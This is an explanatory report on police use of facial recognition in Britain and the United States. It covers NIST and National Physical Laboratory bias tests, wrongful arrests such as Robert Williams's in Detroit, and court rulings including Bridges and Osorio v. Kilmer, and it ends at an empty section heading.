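# Police Facial Recognition in Democracies: Wrongful Arrests, Court Rulings and Bans

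## How police search for faces, and what the NIST bias tests found

Facial recognition software measures how closely one picture of a face resembles another. Police in Britain, the United States and other democracies use it to identify an unknown person or to find a known one in a crowd. Britain's national police database added face search in 2013, and South Wales Police began using live facial recognition at public events in 2017. Since then, the technology has led to wrongful arrests in the United States, court cases in Britain, and bans in several American cities, starting with San Francisco in 2019.

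Police use facial recognition in three ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who passes, and the software immediately compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for that day. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer takes a still of a past event from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media and searches stored photographs for the person in it. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs a particular person, usually with a phone, and searches for the face on the spot. Retrospective searching is routine in Britain. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the Police National Database, forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs.

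When police scan faces on the street, a false match may lead officers to stop a passer-by. In a retrospective search, a false match implicates someone whose photograph is already on file, who may have been nowhere near the crime and does not know the search took place.

### From a photograph to a score

Police facial recognition systems match faces in much the same way. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a Court of Appeal case that the campaigner Edward Bridges won over live cameras in Cardiff, divides the process into six stages. First, the police assemble a database of known faces, and the software converts each one into a set of numbers, called a template. A camera then captures a new image. The software detects and isolates any faces in it, extracts the features of each face as a template, and compares that template with the ones on file. Finally, it gives each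 comparison a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

The probe is the image of the unknown person, and the gallery is the collection of known faces that the software compares it with. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the software typically extracts features with a neural network trained on labelled photographs of other people. Those photographs usually don't include anyone in the probe or the gallery.

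A higher similarity score is better evidence that two faces match, but NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that the score is not a probability. Each developer sets its own scale, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the police have the right person. The Court of Appeal's description of the score as indicating the likelihood that two faces match is therefore true only in a loose sense.

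Most systems let the customer set the threshold. With the same algorithm and images, lowering it produces more false positives (reported matches between two different people) and fewer false negatives (failures to match two images of the same person). Raising it has the opposite effect.

In live use, an alert goes to an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. Retrospective searches often use no threshold. The software ranks the gallery by similarity and returns the top faces, perhaps 50, as a candidate list. Grother and colleagues put the false positive rate of these searches at 100%, because every search for a person missing from the gallery still returns candidates. This is why police guidance commonly treats a candidate as an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest.

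### Two hypothetical examples

*Example A: a large gallery.* Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Officers search for a man who is not in the gallery, and the gallery holds a million faces. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If the false match rate is ten times higher for the man's demographic group, the expected number of false matches goes from one to ten, and the chance of at least one rises to about 99.995%.

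The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that it fails for some search algorithms, which do more than run a million separate comparisons and sort the results. The second half of the example also applies the higher rate to the entire gallery, but false matches cluster among people who look alike, so the risk depends on who is in the gallery as well as how many. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which strangers of the same age, sex and race produced false positives at around a hundred times the rate of strangers paired at random.

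In Example B, a live deployment, 100,000 people walk past a camera, and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 20 and falsely flags one in 10,000 of the others. This produces 18 true alerts and about 10 false ones.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| False alerts per alert | 10 in 28 | 36% |

Both percentages are correct. A passer-by who wants to know the risk of a wrongful stop needs the first, while an officer looking at an alert needs the second and should expect more than one alert in three to be wrong. The second figure also depends on how many wanted people happen to walk by, which has nothing to do with the software. If only two had passed, the same system would have produced about 1.8 true alerts and the same 10 false ones, so roughly 85% of alerts would have been wrong. A force and its critics can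 therefore quote very different error rates for the same afternoon and both be accurate.

### What NIST found in 2019, and since

The most widely cited measurements of demographic bias are in NISTIR 8280, subtitled "Demographic Effects", which NIST published in December 2019. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US government files of mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so the team used country of birth as a proxy for race in the other images.

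False positive rates often varied across demographic groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred, while false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of three. On the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most frequent for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least frequent for Eastern Europeans. A number of algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training strongly affect these differences. In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and African Americans and Asians also had raised rates. In one-to-one comparisons, women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Children and the elderly also had higher rates than the middle-aged.

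False negatives followed a different pattern. Black people had the lowest rate in the mugshots, but in the lower-quality border images, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, since American police take mugshots to a standard designed to work for both light and dark skin. False positives, however, appeared even in the best images.

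Most of these figures come from one-to-one verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, as a passport gate or phone lock does. Police searches are one-to-many. The demographic differences usually carried over to one-to-many search, but for some highly accurate algorithms NIST could not detect any difference in false positives. The developers of these algorithms include Idemia and NEC, whose algorithm was on many measures the most accurate NIST had evaluated. NIST (2019) said in its press release that the one-to-many test used 1.6 million mugshots and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. Bias on this scale is therefore avoidable, and depends on which product a police force buys and which version it runs.

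The 2019 figures are also less relevant to searches where police use no threshold. Grother and colleagues call differences in the algorithm's false positive rate "immaterial" in these searches, because the software returns its 50 faces regardless of how well they match. The headline ratios apply much more directly to live alerts and to searches that use a threshold.

These results are now out of date as a guide to current products. NIST still tests new submissions. Its explanation of the results, updated in December 2025, describes a one-to-many trial that searches for 858,098 visa-style photographs in a gallery of 727,975 border images of about 350,000 people. NIST divides people by sex and by four regions of birth. Products still differ widely. One algorithm in NIST's illustration produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for East European women. Another produced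 about 19 times as many for West African women as for East European women. For a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

NIST warns against applying these ratios to other galleries, because a group with more faces on file offers more chances of a false match. Group size can explain only a little of the gap, however. The gallery has 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, a ratio of about 3.4, far below 200. It has only 10,675 West African women, which should have made false matches less likely for them.

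### The British tests

Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). Volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. The laboratory later replayed the footage against a gallery of 178,000 custody images and scaled the results down to the size of an ordinary watchlist.

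At the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the people it should have recognised. With a watchlist of 10,000 it would falsely flag about one passer-by in 6,000, and with a watchlist of 1,000 about one in 60,000. Example B is therefore fairly realistic.

Bias appeared at lower thresholds. At 0.64 there were no false positives. At 0.56, 33 volunteers had at least one, and 22 of them were Black, 8 Asian and 3 white, although white volunteers made up 45% of the walks past the camera. Mansfield concluded that the system was equitable at 0.6 and above, and recommended that police keep the threshold in that range. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence at 0.6 is limited. At the settings that gave the 89% figure, seven volunteers had false positives, four of them Asian, three Black and none white. Mansfield found this imbalance not statistically significant,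 but with so few false positives, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Whether software is judged equitable can also depend on the size of the watchlist. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* tested a rival product on the same footage. At a threshold of 50 on its own scale, and with a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, well above the College of Policing's suggested ceiling of 1 in 1,000. With a watchlist of 1,800 it fell to about 1 in 3,700. The laboratory therefore judged the software inequitable with the larger watchlist and equitable with the smaller one, at the same threshold. No white volunteer had a false alert at that setting.

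In the 2023 study's test of retrospective search, the right person came top in every search for someone who was in the gallery. A police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, reported "no demographic performance variation", but that result did not cover searches where the culprit is absent from the gallery, which is when an innocent person is most at risk. In Mansfield's own data, 11 of the 17 volunteers who scored 0.56 or more against a stranger's photograph were Black, which hints at a demographic difference in such searches.

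The laboratory took up that question for the Police National Database, which runs on different software, from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office published the findings in December 2025. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the table of false positives shows how often a search for someone not in the gallery returned at least one candidate above the threshold:

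| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Sex mattered as much as race, since the rate for Black men was far closer to the rate for white people than to the rate for Black women. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed more true matches. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers it should have found, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

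The laboratory does not give the threshold police use, so it is not certain which column describes real police work. The Home Office says that, at the police setting, the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one to find. In the laboratory's results, that fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are plain. The Home Office understates these differences when it says the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". The test gallery was also only about a hundredth the size of the real database, so the rates are more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how often a real search goes wrong.

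Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents, seen by the Guardian, which show that forces had known of the bias for over a year. They successfully lobbied to reverse a measure against it, arguing that it produced fewer potential suspects. A higher threshold does reduce the number of suspects, and some of those it excludes will be the right ones.

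Newer software may let police search accurately with less demographic bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that later versions of Cognitec's software had already improved in NIST's demographic tests. The government has decided to change supplier. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on an Idemia algorithm reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. When the Home Office published the findings on the old software in December 2025, it expected to start operational tests of the replacement in early 2026.

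### What the laboratories did not test

The Home Office presents the Cognitec tests as showing how the algorithm performs "in operational environments", which overstates how closely the test images resembled operational ones. Laboratory staff took most of the probe photographs and the volunteers took the rest as selfies. Pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes were generally retaken. Each volunteer's gallery photograph was at most a day or two older than the probe, so the tests could not show how years of ageing affect accuracy. Mansfield acknowledges both limits and suggests further testing on poorer images. Grother and colleagues likewise used no video surveillance stills or pictures from the internet. Retrospective searches rely mainly on such images, and a still from a shop's security camera led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams in 2020.

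The National Physical Laboratory and NIST also left human review out of their tests, so the tests did not measure how often officers reject wrong candidates. Grother and colleagues do summarise earlier research showing that people are often poor at matching unfamiliar faces and vary widely in ability, even when they have plenty of time. Their accuracy also depends partly on the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person in the photograph. The Home Office's main safeguard against the bias in its current software is to have a trained operator, and then an investigating officer, check every candidate and reject the wrong ones.

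## Robert Williams in Detroit and the wrongful arrests since

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had nothing to do with. It was the first publicly reported case of a false facial recognition match leading to a wrongful arrest, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU helped represent Williams when he sued the city, and the lawsuit produced an unusually complete record because it forced police to hand over documents and testify about the search.

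### The search

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He spent two minutes inside, mostly with his back to the security cameras. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Robert Williams, alleges that Detroit police let the case sit for five months. On March 8, 2019, a detective requested a facial recognition search on a still from the video, and a Detroit analyst passed the request to the Michigan State Police.

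Michael King, a biometrics researcher working as an expert for Williams's lawyers, reconstructed the search from police records and testimony (*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, 2023). He found that a state police examiner had run the still through three algorithms. Two searched the state's database of about 49 million images, which includes current and expired driving licence photos, and the third searched the FBI's.

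| Search | Photos returned | Was Williams among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank One, state database | 243 | Yes, ninth, from an expired licence |
| NEC, state database | 243 | No |
| FBI system | 0 | No |

Williams's current licence photo was also in the state database, but neither algorithm returned it. These omissions did not rule him out, because a poor image can cause an algorithm to miss the right person, but they made the match weaker than a single "hit" suggests.

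The software ranked eight photos above Williams's, but the examiner, Jennifer Coulson, chose his. In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), she testified that with a clear probe image the right person is usually in the top 25, and that with a poor one she typically looks through as many as 150 candidates. She compares the eyes, nose, mouth and other features one by one but writes a report only on comparisons that produce a lead, so her usual practice would have left no report on why she passed over the eight higher-ranked photos. She rated the still "poor" and noted that the hairline, ears, eyebrows, jaw and overall shape of the face were obstructed or not visible. According to King, her supervisor approved the match within four minutes of receiving it.

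The report sent back to Detroit omitted the similarity score and the other candidates. It included a warning in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead, not probable cause, the standard of evidence the US Constitution requires for an arrest.

### The lineup, the warrant and the arrest

Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. But Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and Bussa failed to arrange a lineup with any of them. He turned to a loss-prevention consultant who had not been in the store and had only watched the same video the police had.

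On July 30, Bussa and another detective showed the consultant six photos, including Williams's current licence photo. The ACLU alleges that the other detective had already told her about the match, and that Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stood a few feet away. She compared the photos with a video still she had brought and picked Williams.

Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He reported that facial recognition had "come back with a hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams. According to the complaint, he left out that:

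- she had never seen the thief in person and already knew about the match;
- the still was dark and blurry, and the thief's face was partly hidden;
- the match was to an expired licence photo and not to the current one;
- police had a licence plate from other thefts that Bussa linked to the same man, and nothing tied it to Williams.

Bussa also did not give the video to the prosecutor or the magistrate. In deciding whether there was probable cause, the magistrate therefore saw what looked like two pieces of evidence and had little way to tell how weak they were. The magistrate approved the warrant in August.

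On January 9, 2020, officers handcuffed Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two daughters, aged five and two. By then the department had adopted a policy against using facial recognition in non-violent theft cases. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody and slept on a concrete slab. When detectives questioned him the next day, he held a still of the thief beside his own face, and they realised they had the wrong man. They said they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later. Bussa had never checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams's lawyers say he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

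Detroit settled the lawsuit without admitting liability, so no court has ruled on these allegations. However, the police chief at the time, James Craig, publicly called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

### Why the lineup was not independent evidence

A lineup tests a suspect against a witness's memory. If police suspect a man because of a fingerprint or a tip and he is innocent, he should look no more like the culprit than the other people in the lineup. A witness who picks the suspect therefore gives the police new evidence.

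That reasoning fails when the suspect comes from a facial recognition search, since he is in the lineup because he resembles the culprit. The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), written for a later Detroit case, points out that officers choose the other five photos by hand, so those people will look less like the culprit. A good memory may then lead an honest witness to pick the innocent lookalike.

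Suppose the odds that the suspect is guilty are 1 to 10 before the lineup, a probability of about 9%, and that a witness would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

| | Ordinary innocent suspect | Innocent lookalike from a search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the witness picks him | 10% | 50% |
| How much a pick multiplies the odds of guilt | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 | 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 |
| Probability of guilt after a pick | 38% | 11% |

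In the lookalike's case the witness's choice adds almost nothing, yet on a warrant application it looks just like any other identification.

The lineup in the Williams case was even weaker than this, because the consultant had no memory of the thief. She compared a still from the video with a photo of Williams, as the software and the examiner had already done.

### The settlement

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as Gander Newsroom reported, and to change how its police use facial recognition. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (June 28, 2024) contains the terms, many of which address a specific failure in the case.

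| In the Williams case | Under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police ran a search over a shoplifting | Searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| The lead report gave no other candidates and no score | The paperwork must list defects in the probe and any other photos of the suspect in the database, and the lead report must accompany the warrant request |
| The consultant had only seen a video | Only people who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup |
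| She knew about the match, and Bussa was in the room | Officers may not mention the match, and the officer showing the photos must not know who the suspect is |
| Police sought a warrant on a match and a lineup | Officers need further independent, reliable evidence and written approval from two commanders |

The most important change is that police need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a photo lineup. The settlement also bars them from putting an image "derived from facial recognition" in the lineup, but that would not have helped Williams if officers read it as covering only the matched photo. The search had matched his expired licence photo, and Bussa had already swapped it for a current photo of him.

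The department must also train its officers, and it may not weaken the new protections for four years. The court can enforce the agreement for the same period, until June 2028.

Detroit also agreed to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead. Auditors had 180 days to check whether each arrest or warrant rested on independent evidence, and the department had to notify prosecutors of any that did not. The audit should therefore have been complete by the end of 2024. Its findings do not appear to be public, and the audit clause does not require Detroit to publish them.

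### Later cases

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. This time the victim, who had seen the culprit, viewed the lineup, and he still picked the wrong woman. According to the ACLU, the detective realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. Woodruff sued the detective, but a federal judge ruled against Woodruff in August 2025.

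Other people have spent far longer in jail than Williams. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail in St. Louis, accused of assaulting a security guard. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, was in custody for nearly six months after officers arrested her in July 2025 on a bank fraud warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Her $10 million lawsuit, filed in September 2026, is pending.

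In some cases police had evidence against the match before the arrest. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. In Florida, Robert Dillon of Fort Myers is suing over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, on the opposite coast. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers blame police for letting "error-prone" software "stand in for an investigation".

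Police can also act on a facial recognition search that someone else ran. The ACLU (2026) has taken up the case of Kimberlee Williams, whom a SunTrust bank investigator named to police in Maryland in 2020. According to the investigator's memo, someone responding to an alert had suggested her as the suspect after using facial recognition software. A police department's rules for its own searches may do little to protect people identified this way.

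The ACLU counts Dillon's arrest as at least the fifteenth known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). When Woodruff sued in 2023, all six people known to have been wrongfully arrested this way were Black. Several later cases involve white people, including Lipps, but Black people still make up a large share of the known cases.

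Biased software is one possible reason, but the higher false positive rates that NIST measured matter less in searches like Michigan's, which return a fixed number of candidates. Black Americans are also overrepresented in arrest photos, and witnesses tend to be worse at recognising faces of another race. The consultant who picked out Robert Williams was white. About fifteen cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

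### Is the software to blame?

Police leaders in Detroit have blamed their officers, Craig after Robert Williams's arrest and his successor, James White, after Woodruff's. They have a point, because the software ranked Williams ninth on a list of possible matches and people made every decision after that. Checking his whereabouts might have cleared him without an arrest.

Police would have had no reason to suspect Williams without the facial recognition search. In a database of 49 million images, the software can usually find someone who looks like the culprit, even if the culprit has no photo there. Careless lineups and thin warrant applications existed long before facial recognition, but they are more dangerous when the suspect was picked out of millions for his resemblance to the culprit.

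Several of these arrests happened despite a rule that a match is only a lead, which suggests that careless police work is not the whole problem. Robert Williams's lead report carried a clear warning to that effect. Detroit had a written policy when police arrested Woodruff, and the ACLU notes that both the city and the detective accepted that a match could not establish probable cause. In Reno, an officer named Jager arrested a man named Killinger after a match. According to the court filing quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none.

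In January 2025, The Washington Post reported that 15 of the 23 police departments with detailed enough records to examine had arrested people based on facial recognition matches without other evidence connecting them to the crime. The 23 were not a random sample, and the Post counted departments rather than arrests, so the finding does not show how common the practice is nationally. It does show that officers also skipped corroboration in cases beyond the wrongful arrests in the news.

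A "lead only" rule has two weaknesses. It usually leaves officers to decide what counts as corroboration, and in both Detroit cases they counted a lineup that depended on the match. It also relies on the officer to tell the magistrate how strong the match was. Detroit's settlement addresses both, so its rules are much better than the warning on the lead report.

### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

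American police use facial recognition widely, but nobody knows how many searches they have run nationally, how many led to an arrest, or how many of those arrests were wrong. The fifteen known cases therefore don't show whether wrongful arrests are rare.

The fifteen cases are a minimum, in large part because of secrecy. For an earlier investigation, published in October 2024, the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from departments in 15 states. The ACLU notes that the reporters found authorities routinely failed to tell defendants they had used facial recognition. A defendant who does not know about the search cannot challenge it, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a trial may never find out.

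Craig once estimated that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself. That is not a wrongful arrest rate either, because most candidates in any search are the wrong person, and a wrongful arrest happens only if police arrest one of them. Detroit's settlement requires weekly reports on how many searches its police run and how many leads those searches produce, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing which leads were wrong.

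### The Kentucky ruling

The most direct court ruling so far came on November 6, 2026, in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fraudulent check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran an image from the bank's camera through facial recognition software. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), reports that the results pointed to both Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man, who had a Facebook profile. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

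Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. As ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports, he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Florence's police, like Detroit's, already had a policy that a match was only a lead.

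Kilmer had asked for qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. Meredith refused it at the motion-to-dismiss stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He can appeal the refusal or ask for immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence.

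The ruling does not bind other courts. It also concerns an arrest allegedly based only on a match, whereas police in both Detroit cases also used a lineup. An officer who shows the match to a witness before seeking a warrant could still argue that *Osorio* does not apply.

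## South Wales and London: the court rulings on live facial recognition

The American lawsuits each began with an arrest, but the main British cases have been about when police may scan a crowd with live facial recognition and who decides which people they look for. Parliament has never passed a law specifically on the practice, so judges have had to decide whether data protection law, codes of practice and the police's own policies control it well enough.

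### The two deployments in Cardiff

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at large public events. The Court of Appeal estimated that the police scanned around 500,000 faces, the overwhelming majority belonging to people of no interest to them. Watchlists generally held 400 to 800 people, including suspects, people wanted on warrants, missing persons and people of "possible interest" for intelligence purposes.

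Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had twice been in range of the cameras. On December 21, 2017, a police van scanned a busy shopping street in Cardiff for eight hours. Its three watchlists had 919 entries, including 536 for suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. Eight of the software's ten alerts were correct, and police made two arrests.

On March 27, 2018, the cameras faced the entrance to a defence exhibition while Bridges protested outside. Their only alert correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report about the same event a year earlier. Officers told the event commander she was there and took no further action.

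Bridges lost in the High Court in September 2019. He appealed on five grounds, and in August 2020 he won on three of them.

### The five grounds of appeal

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets police interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under accessible, foreseeable rules that guard against arbitrary use. Both sides agreed that the police had the power to use the cameras. The court had to decide whether the rules limited individual officers' choices, and it found gaps in the rules on who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used.

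The force's documents did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could be used. One document allowed "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone. The documents described past deployments, including at music and sporting events and indoor arenas, but did not require officers to have grounds for thinking that anyone on the watchlist would be at the chosen location.

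The force had compared the cameras to ordinary photography and CCTV. The judges disagreed because the technology was new and automated, and it took sensitive data from many people whom police had no reason to look for. However, they accepted that published local policies could be enough without an Act of Parliament, so a force could fix the problem by rewriting its own rules.

Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the court should weigh the benefits of the cameras against their effect on everyone scanned. The judges replied that his claim was about the effect on him, which was negligible, and that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because other people also experience it.

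That reasoning is open to question because critics of mass surveillance object mainly to its scale, which a court cannot assess by considering one passer-by at a time. The judges did accept that weighing the effect on everyone scanned may be appropriate when someone challenges a general policy. Their finding therefore covers only two days in Cardiff and does not settle whether live facial recognition is proportionate in general.

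Before this kind of data processing, police must complete a data protection assessment of how it could affect people's rights. South Wales Police had assumed in its assessment that it was not infringing Article 8. That assumption was wrong, so the assessment was deficient and Bridges won on this point.

Bridges also argued that the High Court should have ruled on whether the force had an adequate policy document for sensitive data. He lost on this point because both deployments took place before the Data Protection Act 2018 came into force, and the police had since revised the document in line with new guidance.

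The last ground on which Bridges won was the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider whether what they do may discriminate. The police relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which 208 were false. White people accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the true ones, and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias.

The judges pointed out that he did not know the ethnic make-up of the crowds. By his percentages, about three of the 208 false alerts involved people who were not white. Their false alert rate was about three times the white rate if they made up 0.5% of the crowd, but less than a third of it if they made up 5%.

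The manufacturer, NEC, would not release details of the faces it had used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The court thought this might be understandable but held that the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software was not biased. It also held that having an officer check each alert was not enough, since people also make mistakes when identifying strangers. The National Physical Laboratory later tested NEC's software for the kind of bias the police had failed to investigate.

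The appeal succeeded on three grounds, but the ruling was narrow. The Court of Appeal did not ban live facial recognition, and the only remedy was a declaration that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully. The court also noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

### What the Metropolitan Police reported

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) now scans far more people than South Wales Police did. In the year to September 2025 it reported 203 deployments, 3,147,436 faces scanned, 2,077 alerts (10 of them false) and 962 arrests.

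| | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 ÷ 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000 |
| False alerts per alert | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.5%, or 1 in 208 |

The Metropolitan Police's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives only the first rate. The second is also low, far below the 72% in the South Wales review. Neither rate measures how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

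The Metropolitan Police achieved these results with much longer watchlists. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists four deployments on January 6 and 8, 2026, each with about 16,800 people on the watchlist. All four used a threshold of 0.64, the setting at which the National Physical Laboratory had found no false positives. The cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none recorded as false. Police made 15 arrests.

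According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether the racial disparity in false alerts is significant depends on the ethnic makeup of the people scanned, which nobody knows because the system deletes the data of people who do not match. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, found that more than half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations. One was Thornton Heath in Croydon, where 40% of residents were Black. If 40% of those scanned were Black, and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance that eight or more of the ten people falsely flagged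 would be Black is about 1%. If half were Black, it is about 5%.

Ten cases are therefore enough to raise a suspicion, but they cannot show the cause, because a watchlist with many Black people on it would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. The risk to any one person was very small. Even if only a fifth of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, about one in 79,000 of those faces would have led to a false alert.

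The Met says none of its arrests that year resulted from a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people who were falsely flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

Big Brother Watch (2025) raised other objections, calling the cameras a "mass surveillance tool" and arguing that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's figures are consistent with this, since fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. One reason is that the Met's watchlists include people who are under court-imposed conditions but not wanted for anything. In July 2025, for example, an alert in Lewisham led officers to check a registered sex offender's phone or computer use, and they found he was hiding his browsing history in breach of a court order. He went to prison for 20 months.

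Most checks of this kind find nothing. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaches, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other stops may still deter people from breaking their conditions, but using the cameras for this is different from using them to catch fugitives.

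The Met also cites a survey in which 85% of respondents supported its use of the technology. The BBC reported that the question was about using it to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people who were a risk to themselves. The survey did not measure how many Londoners accept the police scanning everyone else's faces.

### The Croydon pilot

Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, in place of its usual vans. It mounted them on street furniture such as lampposts and monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to make stops. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and police made 173 arrests. The Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year and offences linked to violence against women and girls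 fell by 21%.

The cameras may have contributed to the fall by leading police to offenders or deterring offenders from coming. But a comparison with the previous year cannot show how much of the fall they caused. Crime in Croydon might have fallen anyway, and the extra officers could have had an effect without the cameras. Police also tend to choose places where crime is unusually high, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one. Some offenders may have moved elsewhere.

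A fairer test would compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras. For instance, if crime in those areas fell by 8% over the same period, only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall would be left to explain. Choosing at random which areas get cameras first would be better still.

The arrests are more direct evidence, but they depend heavily on where police put the cameras and whom they look for. A trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that it produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

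### Thompson and Carlo

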